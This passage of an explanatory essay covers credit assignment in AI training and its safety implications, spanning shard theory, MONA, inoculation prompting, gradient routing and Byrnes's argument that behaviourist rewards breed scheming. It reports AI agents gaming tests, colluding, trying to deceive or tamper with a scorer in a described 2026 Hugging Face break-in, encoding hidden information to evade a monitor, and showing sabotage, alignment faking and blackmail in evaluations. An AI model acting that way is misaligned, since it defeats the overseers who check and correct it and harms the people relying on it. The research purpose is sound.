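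Better credit assignment can therefore strengthen a reward-seeking motive, but only if the agent already has one and it sometimes earns more reward than the intended motive, as it can when tests are faulty. With a perfect scorer, the two motives would earn equal reward in training, so better credit assignment would not favour reward-seeking.

### Shard theory and the evidence from people

Turner's argument is part of *shard theory*, a wider view that reward builds up many separate values, or shards, each active in particular situations. *ricraz's Shortform* quotes the theory's example of a baby learning to get juice. The baby learns to turn around when the juice is behind it, and to grab and drink the juice in front of it. Reward strengthens both habits and ties them to the baby's growing picture of the world. Other shards form at the same time, and a crude ability to plan comes later. By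 the time the child can think about reward itself, it already wants juice and many other things.

Quintin Pope, one of the theory's main proponents, told the podcast AXRP that the best way to align AI is for its values to form, as far as possible, by the same underlying process as people's. He compares two ways of copying a painting. A photograph reproduces the colours more exactly, but a person who paints a second version may also reproduce the texture or the smell of the paint. Pope worries most about the parts of human values that, like the texture and smell, nobody has thought to specify.

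The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that an engineer, like a camera, might have finer control over the parts that can be measured. Pope answered that the analogy fails there because nobody has a working alternative to deep learning. He believes human learning already resembles deep learning, because the brain learns mostly by predicting sensory input and language models learn mostly by predicting text, both with some reinforcement learning on top.

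This resemblance is in what the two systems learn from. They may still differ in how credit reaches particular goals, as Hubinger suspects. If the commenter's story were true, the loss of feedback would be the kind of unspecified feature that Pope wants to preserve, and ordinary backpropagation would remove it. The order of learning also differs. The baby wants juice long before it has heard of reward, whereas a language model has read a great deal about reward before its reinforcement learning begins.

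Other critics think people are weak evidence in any case, because they are not pure reward learners. One argues that the brain does much more than search for behaviour that earns reward, and that the details of people's fear of death, or of their wish for their children to succeed, don't look like products of reward learning. If evolution built some of these desires in more directly, people's indifference to wireheading is weak evidence about an agent that has only its training reward. A defender can reply that engineers would still call a program with a predictive model and several other parts a reinforcement learning agent. Steven Byrnes makes this argument in his account of how the brain learns desires, which a later section covers. Even if that label fits, the additional parts might be what keeps people from pursuing reward.

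### Which algorithms the argument covers

In 2023 Turner added a note limiting his essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which don't plan ahead. An exchange under the essay shows why this limit matters. Turner imagined an agent trained to seek raspberries, each worth a reward of 1, that comes to a maze with a blueberry worth 100. If the agent foresees that getting the blueberry would train it to want blueberries, it will stay out of the maze, because it wants raspberries.

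A critic replied that an agent able to foresee the change in its own training would also foresee the reward of 100, and that a planning program such as EfficientZero would go for the blueberry. Whether the critic is right depends on how the agent chooses between plans. An agent that ranks plans by predicted reward will enter the maze, but one that ranks them by values it has already learned may never enter, so its training would never include a blueberry.

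A later critic went too far in dismissing the model-free class as largely obsolete and saying that it excludes language models, since PPO is on Turner's list and GRPO is a close relative. Language models do differ from the agents Turner had in mind, because they can reason about consequences in words and have already learned from other training before reinforcement learning starts. In 2022 he wrote that he had not yet tried to analyse the effect of this earlier training.

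Turner has since withdrawn part of his argument for that reason. Unlike an agent that starts from nothing, a language model can already have thoughts about reward, which training could then strengthen. He also worries that models pick up the idea from their training text that clever AIs always try to get reward, and then behave accordingly. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it unprompted. He says a system would prove him wrong if, without instructions to maximise reward, it chose reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks and tried to influence the reward signal itself.

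### Do trained models reason about their scorer?

Turner distinguishes seeking reward for its own sake from *specification gaming*, satisfying the letter of a task in an unintended way. For example, a coding model games the specification when it writes the expected test answers directly into its program. He found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, took shortcuts like this more than any other model he had used, but he regards nearly all known cases of reward hacking as specification gaming. When an earlier Anthropic experiment gave a model the chance to rewrite its own reward function, the model did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials.

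By 2026 the evidence included models' written reasoning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* calls a model a *reward-seeker* if it aims at its grader's judgements instead of the behaviour its designers intended. It cites earlier work in which saved training versions of several leading models reasoned explicitly about what the grader wanted, without special prompting. This removes one obstacle to reward-seeking in Turner's original argument, because credit assignment can strengthen such thoughts once they occur.

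A model's thoughts about reward don't show how much weight it gives them. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do this" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating a phrase common in writing about AI. It may also want reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) separates some of these possibilities. In its test, the user claims to be one of the assistant's graders, and a second model reads the assistant's private reasoning. The second model records separately whether the reasoning mentions the grader, whether it gives the grader as a reason to answer, and whether it expresses suspicion of a test. Without this separation, a model that mentions the grader only because it suspects a trick would look like a reward-seeker.

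The largest body of evidence comes from an incident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed.

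The agents soon worked out how to produce the required answers without doing the tasks. But they had read the benchmark's paper and believed a scorer would check their transcripts and fail them for cheating, so they set out to deceive or tamper with the scorer. OpenAI was not running that check, and the answers would have earned full marks.

An AI system labelled the motives that 100 agents expressed as they joined the attack. It labelled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of other attempts. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions or records for about 30. METR had no time to check these labels carefully. The 97% also isn't an estimate of how common the motive is among agents in general, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and these 100 all joined during the hour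 when the most agents were joining.

The incident shows that current agents can form detailed beliefs about a scorer and act on them for days, even when the beliefs are false. Habits that earned reward in the past can hardly explain all of this, since the agents were responding to a check they had only read about. It is less clear whether they valued a passing score for its own sake. A commenter on Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* suggests that they were trying very hard to complete the task and that influencing the evaluator was a useful way to do it. An agent that cared about the task in the ordinary sense could have reported that it was impossible. But if "complete" had come to mean "marked as complete" in training, the two explanations are hard to tell apart. Turner's test doesn't distinguish them either, because an agent with an impossible task never has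 the option of completing it without reward.

Some agents also ran experiments that would probably make their own attempts fail but would give the group information about the scorer. Several expected to fail anyway, so they may have given up little. Another agent cancelled an experiment minutes before submitting its work because the risk to its own result seemed too high. An agent interested only in its own score would have had no reason to volunteer, even with little to lose. Either concern for the other agents' scores or a habit of cooperation would explain why some did. One researcher told METR that training had included collaboration with other agents in certain cases.

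METR's investigation did not cover how training had produced any of this. METR has called for investigators to examine that too, including whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour, as The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Even those findings would not settle the role of credit assignment, because a flawed scorer can reward cheating under any credit rule. To isolate the rule's effect, researchers would need to train two copies of a model on the same tasks with the same flawed scorer, one with equal credit and one with finer credit. They could then change what each copy believed about its scorer, keep the task the same, and compare how much each copy's behaviour shifted to match the new belief.

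## Limiting or redirecting credit to make training safer

Designers can limit or redirect credit without waiting for the result of such an experiment. They can decide in advance that certain outcomes will never affect the credit for certain actions, or they can leave the reward alone and change what the model learns from it. Both approaches deliberately depart from human credit assignment, though some of the designs copy a different human practice, such as approval by a supervisor.

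### Prediction, action and myopia

In his 2019 essay *The Credit Assignment Problem*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski treats credit assignment as turning feedback into improvements in strategy. He argues that this is harder for a learner that acts than for one that predicts. If a forecaster gives rain a 30% chance and it rains, the estimate should have been higher. But a reward of 5 doesn't show whether another action would have brought 3 or 8, so the agent needs a prediction to compare the reward with, such as one from a value function.

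This arrangement fails if the part of the agent that acts can tamper with the part that predicts, because the acting part could then learn to bias the predictions in favour of its own choices. Demski's example of misdirected credit comes from *classifier systems*, which the computer scientist John Holland began to study in the 1970s. These programs consisted of many small rules that paid one another. A rule that produced a good result passed money back to the rule that had activated it, and that rule then paid the one before it. The payments supported useful chains of rules, but also parasites, which collected money for activating useful rules and contributed nothing.

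Demski described a protected predictor as *myopic*, meaning that training does not credit its actions with their distant effects. The predictor gets credit for making the present prediction accurate, but not for steering events so that later predictions become easier. Demski conjectured, without claiming much confidence, that every workable way of assigning credit encourages some form of myopia. A commenter objected that Reinforce, the method that Lehmann and colleagues fitted to people's choices, learns to act without predicting anything. Its mistakes average out over time, like the credit for idle steps in the key example. Demski accepted this as a plausible counterexample but suspected it works only if the agent keeps returning to similar situations.

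People's predictions are only partly protected from their wishes. Demski suggests that this may be enough for people because they can't fully choose what to believe. A fully protected predictor would therefore have a stronger version of the protection people already have.

Demski conjectures that any learning method is somewhat myopic. An engineer could also add myopia deliberately, so that training never credits an action for setting up a reward hack several steps later.

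### Approval in place of later reward

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) describe a method of this kind, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), developed at Google DeepMind. It targets *multi-step* reward hacking, in which the agent needs at least two steps to get the undeserved reward.

In state sₜ, ordinary training favours the action a with the highest value of

r(sₜ, a) + E[γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …],

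where E stands for the average over what might happen next. MONA favours the action with the highest value of

rᴵ(sₜ, a) + rᴬ(sₜ, a).

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's judgement of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. With rᴵ alone, the agent would be trained on discounted credit with γ = 0 and would learn nothing about planning. Adding rᴬ lets it learn long plans, provided that each step looks useful to the overseer.

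For example, suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program, and its second reward is the share of its own tests that the program passes. The figures below are invented, and γ is 1.

| First action | Overseer's score for the tests | Later reward for the program | Ordinary credit for the tests | MONA credit for the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
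| Trivial tests | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

Under MONA, the overseer's slight preference for thorough tests is enough to make them the better choice. Under ordinary training, trivial tests also get credit for making the second step easy, so thorough tests would be the better choice only if the overseer noticed how serious the problem is and scored trivial ones below 0.5. If the overseer couldn't tell the two apart and gave both 0.9, ordinary training would favour trivial tests by 0.4, while MONA would favour neither.

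In the first of three environments Farquhar and colleagues studied, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests and then a program. Another language model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The researchers used the same rewards for ordinary training and MONA, and changed only whether later rewards affected the credit for earlier actions. In ten runs of each, ordinary training earned more measured reward, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests because the agent had learned to write tests that were correct and very easy to pass. The MONA agent earned less measured reward and wrote better programs. The researchers had told the model to act as a "bad programmer" so that training had something to improve, and they believe this affected which strategies it tried.

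In the second environment, the agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the rewrite. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers constructed the data so that the correct decision always matched nationality but matched the sign of the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. Agents trained in the ordinary way scored higher than was possible without knowing nationality, yet almost never triggered the monitor, because they had learned to encode nationality in the tone of the rewrite. For a Welsh teacher, who should have been accepted according to the data, one rewrite described a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the rewrite described the same income and expenses as leaving "very little disposable income". Swapping nationalities in this way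 greatly reduced the ordinary agent's score but didn't change the MONA agent's, which was about as high as possible without using nationality.

The third environment was a small grid in which the agent had to push one block into a hole. A camera watched the hole and ended the episode when it detected a block going in. An agent that first pushed a block in front of the camera could score twice. The fully myopic agent didn't learn to do this, but agents that optimised over longer stretches of time did. When the researchers made the overseer's judgements less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, though, some horizons gave good performance without the hack.

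### What the overseer must not see

Approval protects against these hacks only if it doesn't depend on the action's actual results. In the loan task, the researchers tried basing approval on the decision that a separate, frozen copy of the model made after reading the rewrite. The agent soon learned to steer the frozen copy through the rewrite's tone, and nationality affected the decisions again. The need to keep approval independent of results also rules out step scores based on continuations, such as Math-Shepherd's. These scores make credit more accurate, but they also reward steps that prepare a successful hack.

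A designer can choose how strict to be. The strictest option in Farquhar and colleagues' list is for the overseer to ask whether the action would help the overseer finish the task personally. They expect that overseers should often instead judge how useful the action would be if the agent carried on, without watching it do so. The overseer could also consult a prediction market, but traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward and recommend the hack.

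MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, the agent could still write a program that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. The agent also still has an incentive to persuade the overseer that a bad action is good. Removing an incentive to hack does not guarantee good behaviour either, since a model may have acquired the aim of hacking elsewhere in its training.

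MONA's main drawback is that the agent can't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol partly with a move that expert observers first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA. They think the method was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025, and they recommend it mainly for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which agents spent days trying to deceive or tamper with a scorer, makes multi-step hacking seem less remote than it did in early 2025. Nobody has tested MONA on agents that work for days, so we don't know whether it would have prevented the attack.

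An agent trained with MONA learns less like a person than an ordinary agent does. After a single reward, Lehmann and colleagues' participants credited a button press made two moves before the goal, whereas a MONA agent would credit it only if an overseer had already judged it promising. MONA does resemble how many organisations work, in that a manager approves a proposal because it looks sensible, before anyone knows how it will turn out. But it leaves out the usual next step, in which the manager sees the results and thinks better or worse of whoever proposed it.

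### Permission to hack during training

MONA changes which rewards an action gets credit for, while *Inoculation prompting* keeps the rewards the same and changes the instructions the model sees during training. If a training task can be hacked, the developer adds a prompt that permits or even requests the hack, then removes the prompt after training.

The best-known test is a November 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, summarised in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026). Models that learned to hack coding tasks in reinforcement learning went on to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as sabotaging safety research, reasoning about harmful goals and pretending to be aligned. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad misbehaviour *emergent misalignment*. When a prompt said that hacking was acceptable, the models still learned to hack but did not develop the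 broader misbehaviour. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since used this method in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

A smaller update alone doesn't explain the effect. Suppose a model hacks 10% of the time without the prompt that permits hacking and 80% of the time with it, and every hack earns a reward of 1. If the model chooses between two actions and hacks with probability p, each rewarded hack pushes it towards hacking by 1 − p, which is 0.9 without the prompt and 0.2 with it. But the prompted model hacks eight times as often, so its average push per attempt is larger, at 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 compared with 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The effect more likely depends on which tendency the push strengthens. A hack is consistent with a tendency to cheat, but when the prompt permits it, it is also consistent with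 a tendency to follow instructions.

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, on 103 programming problems whose tests they had made incorrect. The model could pass only by cheating, for instance by ending the program before the tests ran. They then measured misbehaviour in other settings, such as whether the model would frame a colleague, or blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system from being introduced. Over five training runs, models that had learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on the combined measure, where higher is worse. Models trained with an inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

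They also tried giving the model the same message before the reinforcement learning, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults. The model came to speak well of hacking and defended that view under pressure. But after it learned to hack, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than with no preparation. A model's stated beliefs about an action may therefore be a poor guide to what it will learn from being rewarded for it.

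Other replications of inoculation have had mixed results. Golechha and colleagues (2026), whose misbehaviour tests Jose and Stastny used, found no measurable benefit in the models they trained. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small Qwen models hacked almost every time with the prompt and almost never after the researchers removed it. Africa and Holmes call the protection against hacking in reinforcement learning only partial, citing *Steering RL Training*, which compares several countermeasures.

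### Hidden or removed?

Even when inoculation works, the model has usually learned the bad behaviour and shows it only under certain conditions. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), one of the papers that introduced the method, describes models trained on insecure code with a prompt that called them malicious and evil. The models behaved well by default, but the prompt "You are evil" easily brought the misbehaviour back.

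Innocent prompts can also bring back behaviour that inoculation had suppressed. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) inoculated GPT-4.1 against a set of training answers that matched the biography of Adolf Hitler. The inoculation prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without inoculation, the trained model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time in the format of the training answers. The inoculated model did so nearly every time when the inoculation prompt was present, and almost never without it. An instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters also brought the Hitler persona back at substantial rates. The model seems to have tied the behaviour to the form of the prompt more than to its meaning.

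The models in these experiments mostly learned from text they had not written. In reinforcement learning a model learns from its own attempts, which appears to help. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under a prompt requesting them, then asked it unrelated questions with the prompt still present. It gave misaligned replies 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers and 11.6% if it had written them itself. In the second case, harmless or opposite versions of the prompt no longer had any effect. But learning from its own answers did not substantially help Qwen3-32B.

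Africa and Holmes try to prevent users from triggering the bad behaviour. They train a new token to stand for that behaviour, use it as the inoculation prompt and delete it before release so that users cannot type it. They tested this on models trained to give reckless advice about extreme sports. After a version of inoculation that used an ordinary English prompt, typing that prompt made a Qwen model give misaligned answers 32% of the time. With the deleted token, the rate was 0.1%. The method failed against flattery and harassment, and attackers who had the model's weights could recover some of the misbehaviour in two of the three models. Africa and Holmes conclude that their method hides the behaviour rather than deleting it.

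*Gradient routing* comes closer to deletion by controlling structural credit directly. Developers flag the bad examples, send their updates into a separate set of weights, and remove those weights before release. In Africa and Holmes's comparison, gradient routing left less of the bad behaviour than their own method did, but two of the three models also lost more of the good behaviour in the same data. Unlike MONA, gradient routing also depends on someone flagging the bad examples, so a hack that nobody notices will still train the ordinary weights.

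Neither method has a close human counterpart, since people cannot choose which of their synapses an experience will change and then have those synapses removed. Ordinary inoculation does have one. A security tester who breaks into an office at the owner's request is unlikely to become a burglar, because the request explains the break-in. Similarly, Dorfman and colleagues found that people learn less from an outcome when something else accounts for it. Inoculation gives a model that outside explanation. However, being told *not* to test an office's security would not make a person start burgling offices, whereas some inoculated models do something close to that.

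*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) borrows from a different practice, in which people behave one way for a quick check and another for a thorough audit. The method labels each training example with the strength of the evaluation behind it, so the model can learn how behaviour should change as evaluation improves, instead of simply disconnecting what it learned from weak rewards. So far, only two small experiments support the method.

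### Correct answers and bad reasoning

Changing the prompt can make a model worse even when every answer it learns from is good. In the 2025 experiment *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, GPT-4o-mini solved programming problems that came with a few tests, one of them wrong. A hack was a program that made a special exception to pass the wrong test. The researchers first told the model to pass the tests even if that meant making exceptions, and it hacked 28% of the time. They sampled ten answers to each problem, discarded every hack and checked the rest by hand, which left 146 honest answers. Then they removed the instruction to hack from the prompts and trained the model on those answers.

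On new problems of the same kind, the trained model hacked significantly more often than before training. A second copy, trained on the same honest answers with the instruction still in place, hacked less often than it had before training.

The researchers attribute the difference to the reasoning before the answers. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that one was incorrect. In one text, the model considered adding exceptions to pass the incorrect test, then decided to write the correct program first. Training strengthened this reasoning along with the answers. The reasoning was a natural response to the instruction, but once the instruction was removed, the model learned to produce it unprompted.

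The honest answers came from GPT-4o-mini. After training on them, GPT-4o hacked more, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had often hacked before the training, hacked less. In every model, though, removing the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it. The effect is therefore unlikely to depend only on hidden patterns that a model can pick up from its own writing.

Turner, who suggested the experiment, sees it as support for his view that reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it. One critic agrees that it supports a narrower claim, that training on written reasoning makes that reasoning more likely. But the critic says such training might not strengthen the computation that originally produced the words, because an update favours whatever change most easily makes those words more likely. The researchers had not trained a model on the answers alone, which would show how much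 of the effect came from the reasoning. They trained the model to copy selected answers instead of using reinforcement learning, and they say the effect is almost certainly not why leading models hack today.

*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* reverses the procedure. The model writes its attempts under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, and training then updates it as if the prompt had allowed misbehaviour. All three arrangements below use the same reward.

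| Arrangement | Prompt while the model writes | Prompt during the update | Later behaviour without the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation in reinforcement learning | Permits hacking | Permits hacking | Less misbehaviour in most studies |
| Recontextualization | Discourages hacking | Permits hacking | Less hacking and deception |
| The perfect-labels experiment | Encourages hacking | Doesn't mention hacking | More hacking, at least in models that rarely hacked before |

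The perfect-labels result resembles the eligibility trace, the more primitive side of human credit assignment. Training strengthened even thoughts that the model had considered and rejected. A person might work out afterwards which thought was responsible for the answer, but the training included no such step.

### Keeping the reasoning from the grader

Many safety researchers oppose letting the grader read the reasoning and penalise any talk of hacking, though it is an obvious remedy. The written reasoning is one of the few ways to notice that a model is hacking, and a model penalised for mentioning it may stop writing down what it is doing.

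Suppose a model makes four attempts at a task. Two fail honestly and score 0, and two pass by hacking and score 1. The model states its plan to hack in its reasoning for one of the hacks but not the other. If the grader sees only the results, the group average is 0.5 and each hack gets an advantage of +0.5 (leaving out the division by σ). Training then encourages hacking but not concealment. If the grader also reads the reasoning and gives the open hack 0, the average falls to 0.25. The open hack now gets −0.25 and the concealed one gets +0.75, so the penalty has increased the concealed hack's credit by half. A grader that caught both hacks would not have this effect, but developers can't count on catching every hack.

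As a precaution, the training software in Anthropic's 2025 study removed the model's reasoning from each response before grading it, according to Dubiński and colleagues. The model still learned from the reasoning, because credit for the result applied to everything the model had written. So hiding the reasoning from the grader removes the direct reward for reasoning that looks good, but leaves the indirect reward for reasoning that leads to a high score.

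The loan experiment suggests that credit for the outcome can make a text misleading even when honesty isn't penalized. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so that it *rewarded* mentions of nationality. The agent still encoded nationality in the tone of the rewrite instead of mentioning it. The researchers think the model tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training, and that this affected which ways of passing on the information it discovered. The rewrite was a document rather than private reasoning, but in both cases the model's later decision depends on what it wrote earlier. Farquhar and colleagues advise against crediting earlier steps with the final outcome in any system trained with a monitor, unless its developers can tolerate encoded reasoning.

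Grading only the result is close to ordinary human practice, because employers judge employees' work without being able to read their minds. Unlike employers, developers can read a model's reasoning. To keep that reasoning informative, they choose not to reward or punish it. Similarly, a doctor who promises confidentiality gives up the chance to punish a patient for what they admit, in exchange for hearing the truth.

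## Switching learning off selectively, as human social instincts may do

The methods in the last section keep certain outcomes from affecting certain actions or weights, and the brain may do something similar. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, suggests in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) that human compassion lasts partly because the brain stops updating it when no other person is present. His main subject is brain-like AGI, his term for a future general AI that would use learning algorithms similar to the brain's.

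### Two learning algorithms

Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to use a form of *actor-critic* reinforcement learning, in which an actor chooses what to do and a critic learns a value function. It would also plan using a model of the world. Two learning algorithms would run continuously, as he thinks they do in people. One learns what the world is like, and the other updates desires based on reward, using TD learning or something close to it.

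Learning that Kampala is the capital of Uganda doesn't change what a person wants, but trying a new activity and enjoying it makes them want to do it again. Facts still affect choices, because the appeal of a plan depends on what the person expects it to lead to.

The second algorithm keeps moving the agent's desires closer to the reward function, including its errors. If human approval is part of the reward, an agent could get more reward by threatening people until they approve. Byrnes uses *over-sculpting* to describe training that fits the desires so closely to the reward function that they also fit its loopholes. *Under-sculpting* is the opposite fault, in which updating stops while the desires are still wrong or vague.

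Byrnes rules out switching off the first algorithm, since an agent has to keep learning about the world to do anything important. He thinks switching off the second seems more practical. Planning can continue without new desires, although the agent might form useful habits more slowly.

### What a gate protects

A small change to an ordinary learning rule shows the effect. Let V be the value an agent gives to breaking a rule unseen, r the reward it then receives and α the step size. The gate g is a number between 0 and 1:

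V ← V + g·α·(r − V).

Suppose the agent starts with an aversion to breaking the rule, V = −1, but each unseen violation earns a reward of 1. With α = 0.5, the value changes as follows.

| Unseen violations so far | Gate open (g = 1) | Gate nearly closed (g = 0.1) | Gate closed (g = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.90 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.81 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.71 | −1 |
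| 14 | 1.00 | 0.02 | −1 |

With the gate open, the agent loses its aversion after one violation. Slower learning only delays this. At a tenth of the speed, the value turns positive at the fourteenth violation. Closing the gate preserves the aversion indefinitely.

A closed gate would also preserve a mistaken aversion. If V is instead the value of sitting in a garden with harmless spiders, and every visit would bring a reward of 1, a closed gate keeps V at −1 however often the person visits. The formula contains nothing about which aversions are worth keeping. A designer would therefore need a gate that opens only where the reward is trustworthy.

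People do get stuck like this, a problem the blogger Scott Alexander described in 2021 as *trapped priors*. On Byrnes's account, the brain learns to predict its own alarm at spiders, and the prediction can set off the alarm by itself, which then seems to confirm the prediction. Thousands of encounters with harmless spiders may change nothing, and the person may need carefully designed exposure therapy.

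### Rewards that depend only on behaviour

Byrnes calls a reward function *behaviourist* if it depends only on outward actions and the state of the world. Game scores and models that rate a chatbot's replies are both behaviourist. A *non-behaviourist* reward also depends on what the agent is thinking. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he argues that behaviourist rewards will eventually produce agents that pretend to cooperate while looking for chances to escape control. In practice, a penalty for lying punishes only the lies that are caught, so he expects the agent to learn to avoid getting caught.

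Harsher punishment doesn't obviously help. Suppose an agent gets a reward of +1 for an undetected violation and −10 for a detected one, and overseers detect one violation in five. The average reward for a violation is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, so an agent that can't tell when it would be caught will learn to obey. An agent that can tell will learn a value of −10 for violations that would be detected and +1 for those that wouldn't. Raising the penalty to 100 lowers the first value to −100 but leaves the second at +1, so this agent will still learn to commit violations when it won't be caught.

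Developers sometimes set up fake opportunities to misbehave, known as honeypots, and punish a model that takes them. Byrnes thinks honeypots are useful as a check but won't change what an agent wants. He compares the agent to a prisoner who has been caught and punished for several escape attempts. The prisoner has learned which escapes fail, but he still wants to be free, so if the guards are dead, the door is open and a bus is waiting, he will get on it.

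A commenter objected that overseers only have to be good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit them. The commenter also pointed out that training rewards an action only for results within a limited time, so it wouldn't reinforce a grab for power whose benefits come later. This is close to the reasoning behind MONA, which Byrnes rejects mainly because he thinks it would make agents less capable.

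Byrnes answered that people's plans aren't limited by the period over which they have received rewards, and gave the example of his ten-year-old son, who has a 30-year career plan. He also narrowed his claim to what an agent would want to do if it were sure of getting away with it, leaving open whether it would ever be sure. That makes the claim harder to test, because an agent that is never sure would behave just like an obedient one.

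### Omega and the distant aliens

Byrnes uses a thought experiment to explain why people don't all learn to misbehave when nobody is watching. An all-powerful being called Omega offers him a button every day. On the first day, pressing it permanently protects 100,000 people from HIV but puts an annoying speck of dust in the eye of an alien too far away to ever affect him, and he presses it. The offers get steadily worse, and by the tenth day the button would destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens to get his spouse a small bubble tea. He refuses, even though nobody would ever know.

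An AI with a behaviourist reward might start with equally minor violations, get away with them and go on to worse ones. Byrnes thinks his own case differs because pressing the button does have a downside for him. He feels bad as soon as he thinks about the aliens' suffering, and he regards that feeling as a negative reward as real as the pain of a stubbed toe.

Byrnes suggests an explanation for why the feeling doesn't wear off. In this account, people are born with crude detectors for other people, which respond to faces, voices and certain kinds of touch. The brain uses them to train a predictor, which comes to respond to the mere thought of a person as well. When nobody is there, the detectors don't respond, so ordinary learning would count the predictor's response as an error and weaken it. Byrnes proposes that the predictor keeps working at those times but its learning rate falls to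 zero.

The gate here acts one step earlier than in the rule-breaking example, because it protects a predictor that helps produce the reward. Suppose the bubble tea gives a reward of 0.2, and compassion subtracts from it the strength of the predictor's response, which starts at 1. Without a gate, each thought about absent victims trains the predictor towards the detectors' reading of 0, halving its response.

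| Earlier thoughts about absent victims | Response without a gate | Reward for pressing | Response with a gate | Reward for pressing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.8 | 1 | −0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 1 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −0.05 | 1 | −0.8 |
| 3 | 0.125 | +0.075 | 1 | −0.8 |

With the gate, the agent can go on updating its desires from reward everywhere, since the reward itself still includes the victims.

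One commenter doubted that people are so reliable and guessed that at least 1% to 5% would keep pressing. The commenter thought people behave well largely because they depend on one another and because the police usually catch those who behave badly. Byrnes agreed with nearly all of this. He offers human kindness as proof that such a reward system is possible, but makes no claim about how common it is.

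Another commenter raised slavery as a harder case for the hypothesis to explain. For most of history, almost nobody objected to it, though many people saw slaves suffer every day. If the hypothesis is right, the gate should have been open and those people should have been learning compassion for the slaves. Byrnes replied that indifference needs no special explanation, because a learning algorithm produces it by default. But his *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) also proposes that the same circuit produces compassion towards someone the brain treats as a friend and spite towards an enemy. His follow-up, *Social drives 1* (2025), covers the range from compassion to dehumanisation. Copying the gate alone would therefore not be enough to make an AI care about people. Byrnes warns that an AI with social instincts might feel compassion for other AIs and none for humans.

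Moving part of the reward inside the agent also gives the agent something new to exploit. A commenter observed that an agent could learn to fake the internal sign of sincerity, just as it might learn to deceive an outside judge. Byrnes partly agreed, since his pessimistic argument also applies to some non-behaviourist rewards. People have a mild version of this problem. Someone who stops reading about a famine escapes the discomfort without helping anyone, and no way of selectively switching off learning prevents that.

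### What neuroscience supports

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning part, which includes the cortex, striatum and amygdala, and a steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which contains innate drives such as hunger and pain avoidance. He is very confident about this division, the innate detectors and the predictors that generalise from them. Nearly all animals behave differently towards their own species, in mating and parenting for example, so they must have some way of recognising its members. He feels "pretty good" about the selective learning rates, but calls his specific accounts of compassion and other social drives speculative and oversimplified.

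The gate has no known mechanism. Byrnes suggests that the steering part might set the error signal to zero, or that a separate signal, perhaps the chemical messenger acetylcholine, might control the learning rate, but he says he doesn't know. No one has located the signal that would mark a thought as being about another person. To look for it, he proposes finding the brain's face detector, tracing where its outputs go and studying those places one by one.

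Rats sometimes help each other in experiments. In one, rats chose the arm of a maze that benefited another rat. In another, they freed trapped rats, but only those they were friendly with. Byrnes doesn't count this as evidence for his circuit, because a simpler explanation could account for it. A happy rat might squeak in a way that other rats find rewarding.

There is better evidence that people adjust how much they learn in general. Participants in Dorfman and colleagues' gold-mining experiment in effect set g between 0 and 1 when a hidden agent had probably interfered. But they were learning about mines, and none of the experiments covered so far tested whether compassion stops changing when other people are absent.

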